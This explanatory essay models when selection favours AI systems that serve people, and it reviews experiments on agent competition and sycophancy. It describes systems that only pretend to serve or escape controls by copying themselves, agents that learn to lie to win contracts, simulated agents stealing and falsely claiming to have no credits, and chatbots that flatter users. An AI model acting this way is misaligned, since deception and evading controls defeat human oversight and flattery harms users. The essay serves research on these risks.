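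The model runs in cycles of training and deployment, each lasting between three months and a year. In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance has a yield of *m*, meaning it can finance *m* instances in the next cycle. An instance that serves people loses a share *c* of its yield.

With probability *p*, a cycle brings a shock instead, such as a faulty update that corrupts the shared weights and stops every copy. The lineage can restore some copies itself, and people can restore more. People help a serving copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* = 0.5 means they choose at random and *s* = 1 means they never make a mistake. In normal cycles, they can also give the copies they choose extra resources worth a share *B* of the yield.

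Suppose that *p* = 0.1, *c* = 0.2, *s* = 0.9 and *m* = 1.5, and that people give no rewards in normal cycles. After a shock, people's help is worth one copy to each instance that gets it, and the lineage's own backups are worth a tenth of a copy to every instance.

| | Copies after a normal cycle | Copies after a shock | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving instance | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 1.18 |
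| Self-directed instance | 1.5 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 1.37 |

Serving instances do worse in nine cycles out of ten, and they do worse on average. Selection can still favour having some of them.

### Why a mixture grows fastest

Growth compounds, so the size of a lineage after many cycles depends on the product of its growth factors. One very small factor can ruin a product. For example, a lineage that grows by half and then keeps only a fifth of its copies ends up at 30% of its original size. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is the one whose growth factor has the highest average logarithm. If a share *f* of the copies serve people, that average is:

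0.1 × ln(0.2 + 0.8*f*) + 0.9 × ln(1.5 − 0.3*f*)

A lineage's average log growth per cycle is 0.204 if no copies serve people and 0.164 if all of them do, but it reaches 0.227 if 27.5% do. Over ten cycles with one shock, 100 copies would become 769 in the self-directed lineage, 516 in the serving lineage and 970 in the mixed one. Without the shock, the self-directed lineage would be by far the largest, with about 5,770 copies compared with 3,280 in the mixed lineage.

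The serving copies work like an insurance policy, which costs a little in most years and pays out in a bad one. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* describes how desert plants do something similar by keeping some seeds dormant even in good conditions. The idea that selection can favour such mixtures when everyone faces the same risk comes from Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo's *The Origin of Behavior* (2011).

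*Alignment by Socialization* gives a starker example, in which the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. Copies that make the wrong choice leave no descendants. If every copy always chooses the task, the lineage dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct. The lineage that grows fastest has 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, although its copies then succeed 68% of the time on average, compared with 80% if they all chose the task.

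*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* points out that fast long-run growth does not guarantee survival. A vendor with only thirty copies could lose them all before its long-run growth rate mattered.

### Hedge, leakage and substitution

Lo and Zhao's first theorem gives the serving share that selection favours. Let *r* = 2*s* − 1, which is 0 if people choose at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. Let *h* be the lineage's own restoration capacity divided by people's. If *s* is above 0.5 and *rB* is below *c*, the favoured share is:

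*p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) ÷ (*c* − *rB*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) ÷ *r* − (1 − *p*)*h* ÷ *r*

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the favoured share is 0 or 1.

Lo and Zhao name the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of service as insurance, which rises when shocks are common and service takes few resources. Leakage is the help self-directed copies get by mistake, and substitution is the restoration the lineage can do for itself. In the pharmacy example, the hedge is 0.5, and subtracting the other two terms, 0.1125 each, leaves 0.275.

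At that point, raising the serving share by one percentage point improves growth after a shock by about 1.9% and reduces growth in a normal cycle by about 0.21%. Normal cycles are nine times as common, so the two effects cancel out.

The favoured share is very sensitive to the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Change to the pharmacy example | Favoured serving share |
|---|---|
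| None | 27.5% |
| Shocks are half as common | 1.3% |
| Service costs half as much | 77.5% |
| People choose correctly 80% of the time | 5% |
| People choose correctly 95% of the time | 35% |
| The lineage can't restore itself at all | 38.8% |
| People add a normal-time reward of 10% | 61.7% |
| People add a normal-time reward of 25% | 100% |

If the lineage's own restoration capacity rises from 10% to about 34% of people's, the favoured share falls to zero. Even if people never made a mistake, that limit would rise only to about 56%.

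Rewards in normal cycles, by contrast, can fully offset the yield a copy gives up by serving. With *B* = 0.25, a serving copy gives up 20% of its yield and gets back 22.5% on average, while a self-directed copy gets 2.5% by mistake. The two then do equally well in normal cycles, and the serving copy does better after a shock. Full service is best whenever *rB* is at least *c*, however rare shocks are.

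### Benefits that every lineage shares

In Lo and Zhao's model, systems that depend on people don't necessarily evolve to serve them. If people restore copies at random, selection favours providing no service at all, even in a lineage that would die out without human help. By contrast, the writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would probably treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours.

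Suppose that tracking shortages keeps pharmacies in business, so they spend more on stock agents. If this raises every lineage's growth factor by 10%, a fully serving lineage grows by a factor of 1.32 in a normal cycle instead of 1.2, and a self-directed rival grows by 1.65 instead of 1.5. Both get the same proportional increase, although only the serving lineage gives up growth to track shortages. The increase therefore cancels out in the replicator equation, and their relative growth doesn't change.

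A system therefore needs a benefit that its rivals don't get, such as a pharmacy's decision to restore it before them, because it can't rely on being good for humanity in general.

### Who pays for checking

People also have to find out which systems serve them, and this costs money. In the pharmacy example, systems that serve people survive only if at least 78% of the choices between systems are correct. If pharmacies that check are right 90% of the time and the others choose at random, about 71% of pharmacies have to check before serving people gives a system any advantage.

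But a pharmacy that doesn't check gets the same warnings about shortages as one that does. Checking is then a public good, and each pharmacy would do better by leaving it to the others. Lo and Zhao model this with two inherited types of human, one of which checks, at some disadvantage to itself. If both types benefit equally from the service, the type that checks always dies out, and the service disappears too.

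If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on how many people check at the start. If that share is above a critical level, checking leads to more service, which makes checking more worthwhile, so more people check. Otherwise, service declines, which makes checking less worthwhile, and fewer people check.

Human inheritance is an odd way to model this, because inherited change takes generations, whereas a pharmacy can cut its checking budget next year. The problem could therefore develop much faster than in the model. It could also be easier to solve, because one testing body can check a system for every pharmacy and publish the result.

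### When penalties reward pretending

People could also penalise self-directed systems, for example by giving them less computing power. Lo and Zhao study this in a version of the model without shocks or rewards. It has four types of system: one is self-directed, one serves people, one only appears to serve them, and one escapes the controls by copying itself elsewhere. In their example, serving people reduces the yield by 10%, pretending to by 15% and escaping by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the self-directed and serving systems. The table shows how many copies each type leaves for every 100 that a self-directed system would leave without a penalty.

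| Type of system | 10% penalty | 30% penalty | 90% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 91.0 | 73.0 | 19.0 |
| Really serves people | 89.1 | 87.3 | 81.9 |
| Appears to serve people | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Escapes the controls | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

Selection favours real service only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is smaller, self-direction still does better than service. A larger penalty hurts honest systems so badly when evaluators misjudge them that pretending to serve becomes the better choice.

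Better evaluation widens this range. If evaluators misjudged 5% of systems instead of 10%, real service would win even with a 100% penalty, by 85.5 to 85. But if pretending took fewer resources than serving, no penalty would make real service the best choice. The resources needed to pretend, relative to serving, therefore matter more than the severity of the penalties, and they are hard to estimate before anyone has tried to pretend.

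The model also treats service and pretence as alternatives, although an agent could track some shortages and exaggerate the rest of its record. Harris's model of self-designing AI systems allows for this mixture. In it, people control only how much computing power each system's descendants get. Fitness needn't rise over time, because a system might design worse and worse successors. But it does rise to the highest level the systems can reach if fitness has a limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever reproduces itself.

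Harris finds that selection pushes both real capability and deception to their maximum if people's judgement rewards both and the two evolve independently. In that case, rewarding good work more strongly wouldn't displace the deception. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and changes in people's behaviour, so it can't show how evaluators and systems would respond to each other.

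### After the controls end

Controls may not have a lasting effect either. If people stop using penalties and then help systems at random, shocks are rare, and serving people fully leaves a lineage 5% smaller after each cycle than it would otherwise be, the ratio of a fully serving lineage to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 cycles. That is one human generation in Lo and Zhao's example.

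If people still favour systems that serve them to some extent, the share of such systems can decline slowly enough to mislead them. In three simulated cases, that share averaged at least 87% over the first 50 cycles after the controls ended, although it was on course to fall to 48%, 38% and 20%. Good behaviour in the early years after controls end would therefore be weak evidence that it would last.

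*Alignment by Socialization* considers systems that learn from experience which choices people reward. Later training that rewards only task performance can undo this learning, but it takes longer when the systems have more experience and remember it. Experiments with small neural networks gave similar results. A vendor that discards an agent's memories at each update could lose some of that protection.

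### Enough service for people to do well

Selection can favour some service but not enough to make people better off. In Lo and Zhao's model, service helps the human population grow and self-directed activity slows it. As AI becomes more abundant relative to people, both effects get stronger. If they can grow without limit, the serving share that people need is:

harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

If one serving instance does twice as much good as a self-directed instance does harm, the required share is one third. The pharmacy agents' 27.5% would fall short, and because these agents can multiply without human help, the human population would eventually shrink.

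The decline can also reinforce itself. If people's ability to restore AI systems depends on how many people there are, a smaller population provides less help, which makes serving people less valuable to the systems. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of runs, and the outcomes differed because of shocks. In one run that went well, five shocks in the first human generation held back the AI population while people's restoration capacity grew, whereas a run that went badly had only one.

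If AI systems can't recover from shocks without people, the worst outcome, in which the human population shrinks towards zero, can't happen. As the population shrank, the systems would fail to recover and would do less harm.

Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of assumptions from ranges they chose themselves. The favoured share was high enough for people in only 2.4% of them, but in 36.4% when they added a 20% reward in normal times. These percentages aren't probabilities of real outcomes, since nobody knows how common such shocks are or how much a typical service costs. But the increase suggests that rewarding service all the time is much more reliable than rewarding it only after a disaster.

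### How much of this applies to real systems

The model's two behaviours leave out payment, the most common reason to serve people. A pharmacy pays its agent to order the right medicines, and an agent that orders badly loses the contract. When buyers can see and value the work, the reward probably already exceeds the cost, so selection favours full service. The harder case is service that nobody pays for, such as tracking shortages for everyone or keeping records that a rival could easily take over. The freight agent that hoards its notes could be excellent at its paid job and still fail to provide this kind of service.

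The shocks are less realistic. After an ordinary outage, engineers restart every copy regardless of how it behaved, which is random restoration in the model's terms and gives service no advantage. A recall after a scandal fits better, because customers then decide which systems to take back. But a scandal isn't random. If self-directed behaviour causes some shocks, service has the further advantage of making them less likely.

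A more serious problem is that the model assumes each copy chooses independently. Copies with the same weights and instructions may well make the same choice, and a lineage can't hedge if all its copies act together. Lo and Zhao find that in this extreme case, selection favours either full service or none, except in a tie. With the pharmacy agents' numbers, it favours full service only if the agents' restoration capacity is below 2.4% of people's. At 10%, the favoured serving share falls from 27.5% when copies choose independently to zero when they all act together. A vendor could restore some variety by giving copies different instructions, but it would have to do this on purpose.

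The effects on human population growth are the most speculative part of the model. Birth rates don't depend in any simple way on how helpful AI systems are, and a plateau would probably be much shorter than the many human generations the simulations cover. The human side of the model may be more useful as a measure of people's wealth or control over resources, though Lo and Zhao didn't design it for that.

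### What a plateau would change

A plateau would give people more time to learn which systems serve them. In the pharmacy example, improving people's accuracy from 90% to 95% raises the serving share that selection favours from 27.5% to 35%. Testers could also study the same systems for years without new models making their results obsolete.

Systems would probably become more reliable too, but insurance is worth less when disasters are rare. If shocks become half as common, the favoured share falls to about 1%. People may also stop maintaining the skills they would need to manage without AI. If AI failures occur in 6% of human generations and staying independent reduces people's growth by 30%, selection in Lo and Zhao's model favours independence in only 20% of people. People's power to penalise AI systems depends on that independence, so the strongest penalty they can impose falls to a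 fifth of what it would otherwise be.

AI systems could become less dependent on people even if their capabilities levelled off. Owners could still let agents restart themselves or rent backup servers, and falling prices would make backups more attractive. In the pharmacy example, giving up 1% of the yield for service brings an average of 0.04 extra copies per instance after a shock. If spending that 1% on backups brought more extra copies, selection would switch abruptly to favouring systems that buy backups and provide no service.

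The number of AI systems also matters. If the same engineers look after 3.4 times as many pharmacy agents, each agent gets less help, and its own restoration capacity rises from 10% to 34% of people's without any technical improvement. Serving people then gives an agent no advantage. A plateau caused by a chip shortage would slow this process, but one in which systems were still easy to copy would not.

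Selection may be too slow to matter much during a plateau. Suppose the mixed lineage and the purely self-directed one start at the same size, and each cycle takes three months. The mixed lineage has about a 61% chance of being ahead after five years and about a 79% chance after 25 years. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of systems after controls end, the median time to get close to the favoured share was between 600 and 2,200 cycles, or 150 to 550 years at three months per cycle. By contrast, developers who wanted their agents to track medicine shortages could train them to do it in the next release.

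## What happens when AI agents compete in experiments?

In experiments, competition between AI agents has selected for wrong answers and for selfishness, but nobody has yet shown it selecting for power-seeking. The experiments are recent and small, and some that use the word "evolution" involve no selection.

When comparing these experiments, it helps to ask whether successful agents left more copies than unsuccessful ones, whether the researchers measured power-seeking or some other behaviour such as lying, and whether the agents knew how to win. An agent that knows the rules may work out what will help it win, which is planning of the kind Omohundro described and doesn't need selection.

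### A market that selected for wrong answers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled test so far. Over 25 rounds, twenty agents worked on arithmetic problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

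Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other instead charged one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote. Agents left the market when their balance fell below zero. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". This process meets all three of Lewontin's conditions.

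A third, neutral condition had no money. Every round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also chosen at random. They ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left (of 20) | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
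| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although nothing there rewarded wrong answers. The model multiplies large numbers much better when it writes out its working, which takes tokens. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model, not the market. Selection for using fewer tokens therefore also lowered accuracy, as Lande and Arnold's equation describes. Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the other market included instructions to double-check calculations.

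The break-even points help to explain why so few lineages survived the token market. An agent facing fines makes money once it is right more than 80% of the time. By the last round, the average agent facing fines was earning about 70 units a round, so bankruptcies had become less likely. An agent that pays for tokens makes money only if it writes fewer than 100, and the average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units a round at the end. About two agents went bankrupt there per round, and in eight of the ten runs all the remaining agents descended from a single founder.

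The neutral condition matters because the model might change prompts in a consistent direction whenever it rewrites them. Accuracy in that condition rose by 29 percentage points without any selection. With only ten runs, the rise wasn't statistically significant, but it may mean the model tends to make prompts more elaborate. If so, as much as half of the improvement in the market with fines could have happened without selection. The true share is probably smaller, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents a round and its prompts went through fewer rewrites. The evidence for selection is much stronger in the token market, which replaced almost exactly as many agents as the neutral condition and finished 57 points below it.

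The agents could not have been scheming, because nobody told them about the payments, the fines or the possibility of bankruptcy. They had no memory of earlier rounds and never learned whether an answer was right. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rules either. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the result looks like selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, since the agents kept their costs low and gave their customers useless answers, but no agent was pursuing its own interest.

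The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the agents never traded or communicated. After a pilot, the researchers also adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. The least realistic feature is that the customer pays full price for wrong arithmetic, although many buyers of advice or research can't check its quality much better.

Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both traits. On average in their results, a careful answer uses 283 more tokens than a terse one and is 84 percentage points more likely to be right. As a rough estimate, careful agents would therefore do better only if the average penalty per wrong answer were above 283 ÷ 0.84, or about 337 units. If the fine were 500 units, customers would have to catch about two thirds of the errors.

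### Agents that learn to win by lying

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could themselves adapt to the competition, unlike those in the arithmetic market. Two agents, each with private information about its real costs and abilities, bid for a contract, and a client chooses between them based on what they say. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget. Another model, which can see the private information, counts the false claims.

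Six models took part, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. After bidding, an agent learned whether it had won, received the client's feedback, rewrote its own instructions and bid again. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the averages for the six models were:

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
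| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns containing a false claim | 48% | 63% |

All six models lied more often after the rewrite, but they had lied in most sessions from the start. Wins rose about sixfold while false claims rose by only a tenth, so most of the gain probably came from better bids or better-chosen lies. When the researchers explicitly allowed deception, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56% even though it made slightly fewer false claims per session.

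The starting win rates are also oddly low. The client was told to choose one of the two bidders, but in the single-round test they together never won more than 16% of contracts with any model. If the client often rejected both, some of the improvement may just reflect bids becoming acceptable to it.

Ying and colleagues also tried to steer the rewriting. They let some agents reflect freely, told some that lying would ruin their reputation, and encouraged others to deceive and to win at all costs. This comparison was much smaller, with three models and ten scenarios, and it explicitly allowed deception throughout. They conclude that deception carries over to new situations better than honesty. When they moved strategies from one scenario to nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every contract after being encouraged to deceive, while Qwen won only 67% after being advised to be honest.

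But the advice didn't make the agents honest. After receiving it, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that reflected freely, although they made them in fewer turns. Gemini also won every contract in the original scenarios after the same advice. So the comparison can't show how a truthful bidder would do, and truthful bidders may have little chance of winning when the client can't check a promise.

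Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once everybody uses it. Their experiment doesn't test that, because each agent revised itself only once and the researchers never removed or copied any agents. They also told every agent that its goal was to win. The results are better evidence that an agent that knows it is competing can learn to lie more successfully after a single attempt. A market that copied the winners could then spread what they had learned.

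### Generosity over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) did copy the winners in an older experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents played the donor game, in which one agent gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. All the agents end up with more if they all give, but each does better in the short run by keeping what it has. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. Donors could see how much the recipient had recently given to another agent.

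Vallinder and Hughes had AI agents play a game for ten generations, and repeated the experiment five times with each of three models. In each generation, the agents played 12 rounds and the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions, and the game began again.

Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally became more cooperative over the generations, and their average wealth grew. Wealth declined among GPT-4o agents in all five runs, though by very little in absolute terms. In sample strategies from the first and tenth generations, Claude's opening gift rose from 40% of its resources to 62%, while GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%. Cooperation among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents looked promising in several runs but then collapsed.

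Even Claude failed to sustain cooperation in two of its five runs. The first generation gave away 44% and 47% on average in those runs, compared with 50% to 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't develop if initial generosity is below some threshold. A small difference at the start may therefore determine how a population of agents eventually behaves, which would make the outcome of competition hard to predict from a model's average behaviour.

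In another version of the experiment, agents could punish others by spending resources to destroy some of theirs. This option seemed to help the Claude agents, which almost never used it. The Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to selection. In the best run with Claude, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and in the best run with GPT-4o they were often less generous. The models may have added their own tendencies each time they wrote a strategy, and the experiment had no neutral condition to measure this. The agents were also told that their goal was to maximise their resources and that the best-performing half would survive.

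### Newer models, and larger groups

The closest follow-up with newer models uses a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a game of 1,000 rounds. Populations of twelve agents then went through a Moran process, which repeatedly copies one agent, favouring high scorers, and removes another at random until only one type is left.

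When runs started with four agents of each type, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style, and neutral strategies won most often in the other two. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the donor game. This difference may be due to the different game as much as the different model, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 2024 result.

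Random errors also weakened cooperation. When they reversed 10% of moves, aggressive strategies won more often in all twelve combinations. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt, their share of wins rose from 2% to 24%. A strategy that punishes defection may also punish accidental defections, and two such strategies can keep punishing each other.

Larger groups did worse. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. Users tended to copy others who earned more. After 2,000 generations of three different games, the results were:

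| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with selfish agents | 44% to 82% | 81% to 91% |
| Welfare, from worst possible (0%) to best possible (100%) | 57% to 91% | 4% to 23% |

One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player can keep one unit or put it into a common fund, which doubles and is then divided equally. A contributor gets back half a unit from its own contribution in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. In both cases a player does better by keeping the unit. But small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperative agents by chance, which almost never happens with 64 players. The all-cooperative groups do so well that other users copy them.

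In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can also punish the partner that cheated it. Agents in Willis and colleagues' games saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't target a particular agent. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, although Zúñiga Bolívar leaves the question open. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulated agents with reputations and reported that selfish ones did badly in every setting.

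A real market could resemble either case. Two companies' agents that renew a contract every month can remember how the other behaved. Thousands of agents that draw on the same overloaded server are closer to the anonymous group of 64, and a plateau caused by a chip shortage would create more such cases. Willis and colleagues leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, which would slow the copying. Their agents were also selfish because users asked them to be, and the users received whatever the agents won. An agent that takes too much of a shared resource for its owner isn't necessarily seeking anything for itself.

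### Five simulated towns

The experiment that attracted the most attention did not involve selection. Live Science reported on it in *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026). In *Emergence World*, a study by the company Emergence AI, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could publish articles, pass laws, trade credits, steal, punch each other and burn down buildings. They needed credits to restore their energy, and the researchers warned them in their prompts that they would die if their energy reached zero.

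Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. In the table, the survival figures and the mixed town's crimes come from Akkil and colleagues, and the other towns' crime counts come from Fortune (2026) and Gizmodo.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | More than 183 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183, in four days | 0 |
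| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 237 | 3 |

These results don't support the headline's suggestion that the agents turned to crime to survive. One of the two peaceful towns survived, as did one of the two violent towns that used a single model. The other town in each pair died out. The agents in the GPT-5-mini town died within a week because they neglected to do what they needed to stay alive.

Claude's agents told the most confirmed lies, even though their town had no crime. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none when the records showed that it did.

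The agents' behaviour also depended on which other agents lived in their town. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. The Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed one, or 0.04% of more than 8,000 actions. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town, and say that repeated runs had similar outcomes but different numbers.

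Agents died, but none left copies. Residents could vote to create new agents, and the mixed town approved one, but that agent never appeared. Without inheritance, the differences between the towns reflect how each model behaves in that environment. Live Science reports that the researchers think the models had time to "evolve" distinct personalities, which here can only mean that individual agents changed over time.

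The study also provides little evidence about power-seeking, because the agents were prompted to seek power. Every agent had to maintain an "Influence" score, which it could raise by getting laws passed, writing articles or asserting "social dominance". The prompt gave punching somebody as an example of social dominance, but added that violence was criminal. One agent's role included using its resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals".

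A better measure would also separate power-seeking from self-preservation. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of AI agents, classifies an attack as self-preservation if the attacker needs the resources to stay alive, and as power-seeking if the attacker was already secure. In the crime counts for the five towns, a theft by a starving agent counts the same as a theft by a rich one.

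### Which results involve selection

| Study | Did success lead to more copies? | What did the researchers measure? | Did the agents know the rules? | Did selection favour a harmful trait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Yes | Accuracy and token use | No | Yes, wrong answers |
| Ying and colleagues | No, each agent rewrote itself once | Deception | Yes | Not tested |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Yes | Generosity | Yes | Possibly, with GPT-4o |
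| Zúñiga Bolívar | Yes | Aggression | Yes, the payoffs | Mostly not, but errors helped aggression |
| Willis and colleagues | Yes | Selfishness | Yes, the payoffs | Yes, selfishness in large groups |
| Akkil and colleagues | No | Crime, deception and survival | Yes | Not tested |

Pilgrim and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of selection for a harmful trait, because they can compare it with a neutral condition and rule out planning. Willis and colleagues show that selection can favour selfish agents once people have created them. No experiment has yet shown that agents that seek power leave more copies than agents that don't.

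*SysAdmin* (2026) measured power-seeking and found it in 1.82% of cases across all the models and conditions it tested, using an AI model as the judge. Human reviewers checked 51 of the cases the judge had flagged and rejected 11. If those 51 were typical, the rate would fall to about 1.4%. The test did not involve selection, and a low rate doesn't show whether selection could raise it, because that depends on whether some versions seek power more reliably than others and pass the tendency on.

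The arithmetic market could be adapted to find out. Agents might run a small business in which they could ask for permissions they don't need or keep records that only they can use. As before, nobody would tell the agents how the market chose which prompts to copy. The researchers would see whether these habits became more common than in a neutral condition, even though no customer had paid for them.

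Such an experiment would need far more than twenty agents to detect a modest advantage. In a Moran process with *N* agents, the probability that a single new variant takes over the whole population is:

(1 − 1/*r*) ÷ (1 − 1/*r*ᴺ)

Here *r* is the variant's fitness relative to the others. Suppose hoarding records gives an agent a 5% advantage (*r* = 1.05), as in the freight example. In a population of 20, the habit would take over 7.6% of the time, compared with 5% for a habit with no effect. Researchers would need more than a thousand runs with each habit to tell the two apart reliably. In a population of 1,000, hoarding would take over 4.8% of the time and the habit with no effect 0.1%, so about two hundred runs with each would probably be enough.

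## Does competition for users reward flattery and dependence?

Competition for users rewards flattery wherever people enjoy it and can't easily see how it harms them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers try several versions of a system, keep the one that users rate highly or return to most often, and build the next version from it. Cowen may well be right that people will copy the AI systems that please them, but those systems won't necessarily do them any good.

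### How users' reactions select a system

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates ChatGPT by training a model to write answers that score well on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. It then gives promising versions to a small number of users and compares how they rate each version and how much they use it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure.

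Small differences in the cancellation rate are worth a lot of money. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts ten months. A version that reduces cancellations to 8% extends the average to 12.5 months and brings in 25% more revenue per customer. The vendor can measure this improvement without knowing whether people stayed for better advice or for praise.

Companion apps probably have the strongest incentive to flatter users and make them dependent. They sell the feeling of company, so customers may not see constant approval as a fault, and the most dependent customers are the least likely to leave. When Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression.

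A company that charges a monthly fee for a general assistant has more mixed incentives. It wants subscribers to stay, but someone who chats for four hours a day pays no more than someone who asks two questions, and uses far more computing power. A flat fee therefore rewards attachment more than long conversations, unless the company also sells advertising or has to show investors that usage is growing.

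A firm that checks results has good reason to avoid flattering AI systems. Suppose a builder uses an AI system to check 1,000 drawings a month, and a flattering version passes five more faulty drawings than a strict one. If each fault costs $2,000 to fix on site, the flattering version costs the builder an extra $10,000 a month, and the site manager knows which drawings were wrong. But if the builder bases its renewal decision on which version its architects like, it may still choose the one that praises their drawings.

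### How much people like it

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. Those given the flattering version became more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

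In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the one that agreed. They tended to say it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

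The evidence for dependence is weaker. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they didn't spend less time with others. The chatbot didn't retain past conversations, and a commercial product that does might have a larger effect. An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT found worse outcomes among the heaviest users of ChatGPT. The MIT Media Lab cautions that this is a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more.

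### Training models to win audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for an audience makes models less honest. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different life stories who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the customers' reasons. In other tasks, the models wrote campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

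El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories per task, and had GPT-4o look for false or misleading claims. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version (50% is a tie) | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
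| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

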